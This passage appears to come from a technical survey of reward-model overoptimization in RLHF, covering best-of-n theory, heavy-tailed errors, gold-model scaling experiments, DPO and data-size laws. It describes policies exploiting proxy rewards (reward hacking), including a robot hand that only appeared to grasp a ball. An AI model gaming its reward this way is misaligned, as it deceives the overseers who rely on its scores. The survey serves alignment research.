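The conclusion is that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This does not make a decline inevitable. Khalaf and colleagues themselves list four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The Gaussian example belongs with steady improvement, because its expected true reward rises with the proxy at every quantile. (Gaussian rewards are unbounded, but capping the extreme ones would satisfy the third assumption without changing the pattern.)

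Even the claim that the curve turns only once is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Best-of-$n$ then averages 0.40 at $n = 1$, 0.61 at $n = 3$, 0.05 at $n = 50$ and 0.99 at $n = 5{,}000$. All three assumptions hold, yet the curve turns twice, first down and then back up. The proof uses a theorem about how often an average can change sign as $n$ varies, but that theorem applies only when the function being averaged is fixed, and the function in the proof changes with $n$. Gui and colleagues avoid this error by limiting the number of turns in the curve to the number in $Q$.

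Khalaf and colleagues use the single-turn result to justify HedgeTune, a method for choosing how hard to select. For best-of-$n$ it has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to quantiles.
3. Find the $n$ at which the estimated true reward stops changing, by solving $\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$.
4. Round to a whole number.

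For $Q(u) = u - u^{100}$, the solution is $n = 10$. In the example with two turns, the equation has one solution near the early peak and another at the bottom of the dip. Neither is close to the best large $n$. A developer could avoid settling on either one by plotting the whole estimated curve. The method also needs true rewards for the sample, for instance from a stronger but more expensive judge.

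HedgeTune can also tune softer selection rules. *Soft best-of-$n$* picks among the $n$ candidates at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between proxy and true reward in the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned soft rule earned roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$. For some of the proxies they trained on preference data, selecting on the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, so the best setting was not to select at all.

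### Light and heavy tails

The shape of the error's tail largely determines what an extreme score means. Suppose correct responses have a true reward of 1, wrong ones have 0, and the error is independent of correctness. A correct response needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a wrong one needs an error of 10. The table shows how many times likelier the score is for a correct response than for a wrong one:

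| Distribution of the error | Score of 10 | Score of 100 | Best-of-$n$ as $n$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 | over $10^{43}$ | always correct |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | levels off |
| Student's $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 | 1.04 | returns to the starting accuracy |

With Gaussian errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that a response is correct. With Laplace errors, the evidence stops getting stronger, so if half of all responses are correct, accuracy levels off at 73%. With Student's $t$ errors, a sufficiently extreme score provides almost no evidence of correctness. Gui and colleagues prove these limits for any bounded true reward.

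Their simulations also show that a test with too few candidates can miss a decline. With up to 512 candidates, true reward rose and then fell when the errors followed a $t$-distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, but it was still rising with 30 degrees of freedom. In theory it must eventually fall in that case too, but only with many more candidates.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its chance of exceeding $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-ax}$ for every positive $a$. Student's $t$ is heavy-tailed, and the Gaussian is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. Their proof constructs a policy as follows:

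1. Choose a high threshold $t$.
2. Raise the total probability of responses that score above $t$ to $c/t$, and scale down the probability of all others to compensate.
3. The average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$, because a share $c/t$ of responses now scores more than $t$.
4. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U > t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so this cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

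Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Raising the share of responses that score above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds about 15 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the original distribution of about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, adding $c$ to the average in this way would require about $c$ nats, however high the threshold.

If the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in its average. For a Gaussian true reward with variance 1, the average gain is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, or 0.024 here. This limit applies even if the error is not independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues call a large gain in proxy reward with no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart".

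The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In this example, the reference policy produces a score above one million once in $10^{18}$ responses, so a method that learns from its own samples would in practice never sample one. Best-of-$n$ has the same limitation. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers a family that includes moderately heavy tails and finds that the proxy reward of best-of-$n$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. Selection therefore cannot reach an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, although the true reward still drifts back to its starting level if the errors are heavy-tailed enough.

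With light tails and independence, the outcome is much better. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the error's factor cancels from the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[V e^{V/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{V/\beta}\big]} .$$

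This is the true reward that the same $\beta$ would give with no error. It rises as $\beta$ falls, without limit if $V$ is unbounded. The error's only effect is to add KL divergence that doesn't raise the true reward. In the Gaussian example with variances of 1, the true gain equals the square root of the KL divergence, which is 1.18 at the divergence of best-of-10 and 2.43 at that of best-of-1,000. Both gains are slightly larger than selection achieves.

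Kwa and colleagues state this result for all light-tailed errors, but the cancellation requires the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ to be finite. Gaussian errors meet this condition for every $\beta$, but Laplace errors fail it when $\beta$ is at or below their scale parameter, and the penalized problem then has no optimal policy.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

Light tails protect the true reward only together with independence. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which $V$ is Gaussian with variance 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. For every value of $V$ the error averages zero. Yet a score above 6 is more than a million times likelier to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. Responses that score above 1 have an average true reward of 0.74, but those that score above 4 average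 only 0.32. At still higher thresholds the average climbs slowly toward 1 and stops there, whereas with independent Gaussian errors it would rise without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre responses the better ones need less luck to reach a high score.)

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for Gaussian errors whose spread varies with the true reward. As $n$ grows, the true reward of best-of-$n$ approaches that of whichever responses have the noisiest scores. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, strong selection does worse than picking at random. This happened in their simulations, including one where the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

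Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the damage sets in. Let correct and wrong responses have Gaussian scores with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$. For small $n$ the higher mean wins, and for large $n$ the wider spread does. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at around $n^\star$ candidates, where

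$$\log n^\star = \frac12 \left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

Let the means be 1 and 0 and $\sigma_c = 1$. If $\sigma_w = 1.5$, $n^\star$ is about 7, and the score ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 71% of the time. If $\sigma_w = 1.25$, $n^\star$ is about 3,000, and the figure is 73%. An accuracy benchmark would barely distinguish the two reward models, even though the second may work with several hundred times as many candidates. The formula gives only a rough scale, because it ignores the share of correct responses and does not locate the exact peak.

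Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, so they also use dependence between error and true reward to explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed. They suggest that responses with high error may activate features of the reward model that are associated with low true reward. They leave open a simpler explanation, that the models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails.

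### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model looked approximately Gaussian. The shape of its score distribution for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed to find jailbreaks. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add only 0.02 to the average reward. This is nothing like catastrophic Goodhart. However, a search cannot cover every sequence, and the measurements are of the score's tail, which only suggests what the error's tail looks like.

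Developers could replace a heavy-tailed reward with a bounded one, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce another error. For instance, a trading agent with bounded rewards would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond those bounds.

In 2026, Gui and colleagues measured this more directly by checking whether top-scoring responses were correct. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks, four language models and many learned reward models. The top-ranked responses were rarely worse than average, and every such case was in code generation. However, 32 responses per prompt are too few to show much about the top 1%, and a defect there would have little effect until $n$ approached 100.

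They looked further into the tail using 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. There was no statistically clear decline in correctness when reward models were given both the question and the answer. When one of the models was given only the answer, correctness peaked at $n = 4$ and was 6 percentage points lower at $n = 256$. The 1% of answers that this model scored highest went from 5 points better than average to 3 points worse. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder eliminated most of the decline, so the unfamiliar input format probably did more harm than the missing information.

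### Rare errors and coverage

A bound that assumes nothing about tails or independence must allow for errors in the worst possible place. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that rewards lie in a fixed range and that the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is $\varepsilon^2$. It compares best-of-$n$ with a better policy $\pi^*$. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ measures how rarely the reference policy produces the responses of $\pi^*$. It is the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over responses $y$ from $\pi^*$, so if $\pi^*$ draws at random from the best 10% of the reference policy's responses, $C = 10$.

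For rewards between 0 and 1, the true-reward loss relative to $\pi^*$ is at most of order

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon .$$

The first term reflects the risk that none of the $n$ draws is as good as a response from $\pi^*$. The second arises because best-of-$n$ can make a response up to $n$ times as likely as before, which can multiply the mean squared error by $n$. If we ignore constants and the logarithm and set $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.11 at $n = 100$, falls to 0.04 near $n = 700$ and rises to 0.10 at $n = 10{,}000$.

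An average error of this size can hide a serious flaw. Suppose that one response in a million scores 1 but is worth 0, while every other score is correct and below 1. Then $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The highest-scoring response is a bad one about 0.1% of the time when selecting from 1,000 responses and 63% of the time when selecting from a million. In the Gaussian example, $\varepsilon = 1$ and the second term allows a gap of 32 at $n = 1{,}000$, but the actual gap is only 2.29 because independent errors are spread over all responses rather than concentrated in those with the highest scores.

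Huang and colleagues also prove that the worst case can occur. For any $n$, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-$n$ loses on the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, or about 0.01 here. The best possible method would lose only on the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.003. Best-of-$n$ can match that lower loss, with $C$ replaced by a stricter coefficient, if no response's probability under $\pi^*$ exceeds its probability under the reference policy by more than a moderate factor.

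Best-of-$n$ sampling generally falls short because increasing $n$ both finds better responses and optimizes the proxy harder. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, separates these effects. It accepts candidates at random with probability proportional to how far their score exceeds a cutoff, and a parameter $\beta$ limits how much likelier any response can become, regardless of $n$. For a fixed $\beta$, extra candidates improve the approximation without optimizing the proxy harder, so the guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows. With the right $\beta$, the method achieves the best possible order of loss, but choosing that $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a developer rarely does.

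## Measured true reward as a policy moves away from its starting model

In theory, the effect of strong optimization depends on where a reward model's errors lie, which developers rarely know. Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly in 2022 and found that the true reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Later experiments have found the same pattern in many other settings, but not all.

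### A gold model in place of people

The policies came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. The gold reward model scored pairs of responses, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring one as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score as the KL divergence grew. They scaled gold scores so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

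One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-$n$ selected these answers:

| $n$ | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
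| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer has the highest proxy score among 10 candidates, but further search finds wrong answers that score higher. Results for single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote their curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$. The gain in gold reward was close to

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \;\text{ for best-of-}n, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \;\text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

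with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the weight of the KL penalty.) They found both formulas by trial and error. The one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a stricter test, because they chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

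The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The Gaussian example from the previous section has only the first term. The optimal policy's true reward rises as $1.41\,d$ with a perfect score and as $d$ with a noisy one, so independent noise lowers $\alpha$ and leaves $\beta$ at zero. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that such noise cannot explain a decline, and they attribute $\beta$ mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

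Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta$ times that distance. Gao and colleagues show their fitted coefficients only in graphs, so the following example uses invented values of $\alpha = 0.6$ for best-of-$n$, $\alpha = 0.375$ for reinforcement learning, and $\beta = 0.15$ for both.

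| KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain, best-of-$n$ | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 36 | 6 | – | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 0.30 |

With best-of-$n$, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The whole gain is lost by 16 nats, but getting there would take about 24 million candidates. With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at about 20 nats and then declines slowly. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-$n$ loses all of its gain at four times the peak's KL divergence, while reinforcement learning loses 39%.

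For both methods, $\beta$ fell roughly logarithmically as reward model size increased. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, so the benefit of size came entirely from the lower $\beta$. The location of the peak is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.125 moves the peak from 20 to 55 nats and raises the best gain from 0.67 to 0.92.

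The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, although Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for it.

### Distance, speed and the size of the policy

Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ did, both for a similar gain and before the gold score fell. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the starting policy. In PPO without a KL penalty, each update starts from the result of the last one, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-$n$. Because of these results, they warn against comparing methods by KL divergence.

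If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of training steps, $d$ grows in proportion to the steps, and the reinforcement learning curve keeps its shape when plotted against them. Training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak would then lose about 39% of the gain. If the true reward depended only on $d$, a faster optimizer would reach the same peak sooner and pass it sooner. Gao and colleagues did not test this. They mostly kept PPO's default settings and warn that other settings might give different trends.

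Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. Runs with different penalties stopped at different distances from the starting model, but their gold scores at any given distance were about the same, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though reaching that distance may take more steps. Ackermann and colleagues improved the gold score at a given KL distance by periodically resetting the reference policy, which also suggests that the path a policy takes to that distance can affect its gold score.

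In the 2022 paper, PPO's built-in limit on how far each update can move the policy, and so how fast it changes, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty on total distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues could not explain this, and they didn't run a controlled comparison of fast and slow training.

Policy size mattered little in a comparison of only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence and their proxy gaps were almost the same, so the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model.

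### Preference training without a separate reward model

DPO never queries a reward model about new responses, so it might seem immune to this problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it is not. They compared DPO with two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three score a response $y$ by how much its log probability has risen since the start of training,

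$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. For each pair of responses, let $m$ be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other one. DPO minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, IPO minimizes $(m-1)^2$, and SLiC minimizes $\max(0, 1-m)$. DPO's loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, whereas IPO's is lowest at $m = 1$, so IPO has a built-in reason to stop.

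They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each model's summaries of 256 test posts with those in the dataset. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs with a weak KL penalty peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In these methods a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, so its robustness may reflect the benefit that Gao and colleagues found for larger reward models.

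The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't favor one of these two formulas over the other.

Since there is no separate reward model to exploit, Rafailov and colleagues offer another explanation for the decline, which is that the preference data can fit many different policies equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The data contain one judgment that A beats B and one that B beats A, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A policy that splits all its probability evenly between A and B achieves this, but so does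 one that gives nearly all of it to C, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest evenly. In a small artificial environment where they could compute every probability, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Among models of the same size, neither training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these statistics could not be used to predict its decline. Penalizing length did not prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a bias toward long answers.

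### Recent replications

Researchers have since repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt to derive a law linking the amount of preference data to the useful KL budget. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the design when the reward model is repeatedly retrained.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied reward models that compare two responses and write out a verdict. The 32-billion-parameter gold model was trained on Reddit stories ranked by votes. The policies learned to write stories through DPO on fresh pairs of their own responses, and a smaller judge picked the winner of each pair. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned first.

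One run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold Elo rating fell from 803 to 501. That 302-point drop means the gold model would rate the earlier policy's stories higher about 85% of the time.

With reasoning judges, the larger policies also peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at the end. These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence, so the apparent conflict with their 2022 result on policy size may not be real. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have exploited the judge more effectively, or it may have moved further from its starting model per step. The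 surviving KL records are too heavily processed to distinguish between these explanations.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used a weak model as the proxy and a strong one as the expert. In one task, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and was trained on its own grades, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 planned alignment experiments and graded its own plans, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert's score rose and then fell within a few hundred training steps. At the best checkpoint, training on the proxy had achieved 8% of the gain from training directly on the expert's scores in the story task, and 39% in the research planning task. The expert's score peaked at quite different steps in runs that differed only in their random seed, so a stopping point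 chosen from one run may not work for another.

Ye and Benton also derive an approximate condition for the peak. Let $U$ be the proxy reward and $V$ the true reward. If a small update changes each response's probability in proportion to how far its proxy reward exceeds the prompt's average, the true reward changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(U, V),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the covariance is over the current policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The true reward should therefore peak when the proxy stops being positively related to it among the responses the policy *now* gives. A reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's responses doesn't reveal when that will happen. In the experiments, the correlation between proxy and expert did fall during training. The condition is only approximate, though, and in some later stages the expert's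 score fell while the correlation was still positive.

Selecting training responses more strictly can also make the trained model worse. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports experiments that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the highest- and lowest-scoring of $n$ responses to each prompt. The length-corrected win rate rose from 45.2% for $n = 5$ to 46.9% for $n = 20$, then fell to 43.0% for $n = 60$ and 42.0% for $n = 400$, even though the training loss could go lower with larger $n$.

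### Cases without a decline

Some experiments found no decline, or almost none. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tests best-of-$n$ on image generation, with a vision-language model choosing among the candidates. Over all 398 prompts, the judged accuracy was still rising at $n = 32$. On the hard prompts, it rose until about $n = 120$ and then stayed nearly flat, falling 0.04 percentage points by $n = 128$. It peaked earlier only on prompts involving new objects, at $n = 20$, and then fell 0.6 points by $n = 32$. But even choosing the best of 128 candidates gives a KL divergence of less than 4 nats from the starting model, so the experiment provides little evidence about stronger selection.

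In several runs by Raychev and colleagues, the gold rating also showed no clear decline. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an 8-billion-parameter judge, it was highest at step 460, the last step measured, whether the judge reasoned before its verdict or gave only a verdict. Across eight matched pairs of runs, the gold rating ended an average of 60 points below its peak with verdict-only judges and 130 points below with reasoning judges. The verdict-only judges also produced the higher peak in seven of the eight pairs, although the reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed set of comparisons.

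When the KL penalty was weakened from 0.1 to 0.002 in a separate series with verdict-only judges, the best gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122. The policies that moved further from the starting model therefore scored higher. The ordinary penalty had stopped policies well short of any peak in gold rating.

Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF. These results do not refute that, because each covers a limited range and true reward could decline beyond it. They do show that a developer can sometimes finish a planned run before true reward starts to fall. How far a policy can move before that happens also depends on the reward model's training data. As *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* points out, a policy can stay within a fixed KL divergence of its starting model and still produce responses unlike any in those data.

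### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model can share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judgment. If both models overrate confident-sounding answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will score higher on both, and the experiment won't detect any harm. In Raychev and colleagues' comparison of judges, the gold model, the proxies and the policies all came from the Qwen3 family. When a larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it picked the story from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, too few to confirm the gold model's ranking.

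The gold model that supplies the "true" reward is itself a proxy, so it can also fail on unfamiliar responses, and enough optimization can exploit it. The one in that study agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the stories the policies later produced. In one run with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories opened with the same line when the gold rating peaked. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, prolonged training made the outputs collapse into repetitive patterns, and they had to stop the runs early. Even in the riddle from 2022, the gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge.

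These flaws can bias a measured curve in either direction. If the gold model shares the proxy's mistakes, the curve won't show the harm they cause, so the real peak may come earlier than the measured one. A gold model that wrongly gives low scores to unfamiliar but good responses would make the peak appear too early.

Lambert describes an experiment in which researchers split a dataset of real preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further increases in the first model's score no longer came with increases in the second's. This method detects errors caused by limited data, but it misses any bias present throughout the dataset.

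Labels can also misrepresent what people want. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained with human feedback, that learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. A gold model that imitated those labels would have counted this as a success. They also thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can.

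## How far a reward model can be optimized, and what extends the limit

More human comparisons make a reward model safer to optimize, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking the amount of data to the peak in true reward. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the largest gain in true reward that $M$ comparisons can support grows with the square root of $\log M$, so returns to extra data shrink quickly. Most remedies for overoptimization aim to get more out of the data a developer already has.

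### What a set of comparisons can buy

The model replaces language with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For any given prompt, each response in the pool is a suitable answer with probability $p$. An annotator compares $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. The reference policy picks among suitable responses without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its KL divergence from the reference policy can average at most $K$. Its expected gain $\Delta$ over the reference policy then satisfies

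$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The proof bounds the gain twice, once by the KL budget and once by the data. Under the reference policy, the reward of the chosen response is an ordinary Gaussian draw. A standard inequality limits how much its mean can rise when the distribution moves by $K$ nats: for every $t > 0$,

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The best choice is $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

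For the second bound, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still $\mu$. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about $2pM$ Gaussian draws, and the expected maximum of $N$ draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response that nobody compared.

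| $pM$ | KL divergence at which the data become the limit (nats) | Largest possible gain, in units of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 5.39 |
| 100,000,000 | 19.1 | 6.18 |

Increasing $pM$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raises the attainable gain by about 22% if one approximates the limit as $\log(pM)$, and by 21% with the exact formula.

A policy optimized against the true rewards could reach the first bound. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ raises expected reward by exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in each direction between it and the reference policy. For Gaussian rewards the two divergences are equal, and the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

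Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can also come close to the second bound. Their construction compares every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which gives their full ranking. It then picks the best-ranked suitable response from as large a sample as the KL budget allows. For large budgets, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. With $p$ fixed and $M$ large, this is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound.

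They conclude that $K$ should grow like $\log(pM)$. With a smaller $K$, the policy doesn't use all the information in the comparisons, and raising $K$ beyond that level cannot increase true reward. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the rule is more useful for deciding how much to change $K$ than for setting its absolute value. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising $K$ by at most $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats according to the upper bound, or about half that according to the construction.

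### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true, or "gold", reward. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, enough for 300 separate pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, enlarging the dataset by adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt. They then applied best-of-$n$ to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 candidates each, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$.

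They fitted the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks for four choices of $f$. Some of the resulting $R^2$ values, where 1 is a perfect fit, are:

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
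| 4B | clean | exponential tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Exponential tilting reweights the 8,192 candidates in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward. This approximates the ideal result of KL-penalized training without training a policy. The noisy labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula, and about a third of them differed from the clean ones.

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but it distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less well. The two fit equally well for the smallest proxy, and statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Because $a$ and $b$ are free parameters, the fits test the shape of the curve but not the size of the gain the theory predicts. They also describe the height of the peak, so they don't directly test the rule for setting $K$.

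The law held even though the theory assumes Gaussian gold rewards and those for individual prompts were skewed. The theory's other assumptions are less realistic. A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and can often judge a response unlike any that annotators compared, whereas the theory assumes it has no information about such a response.

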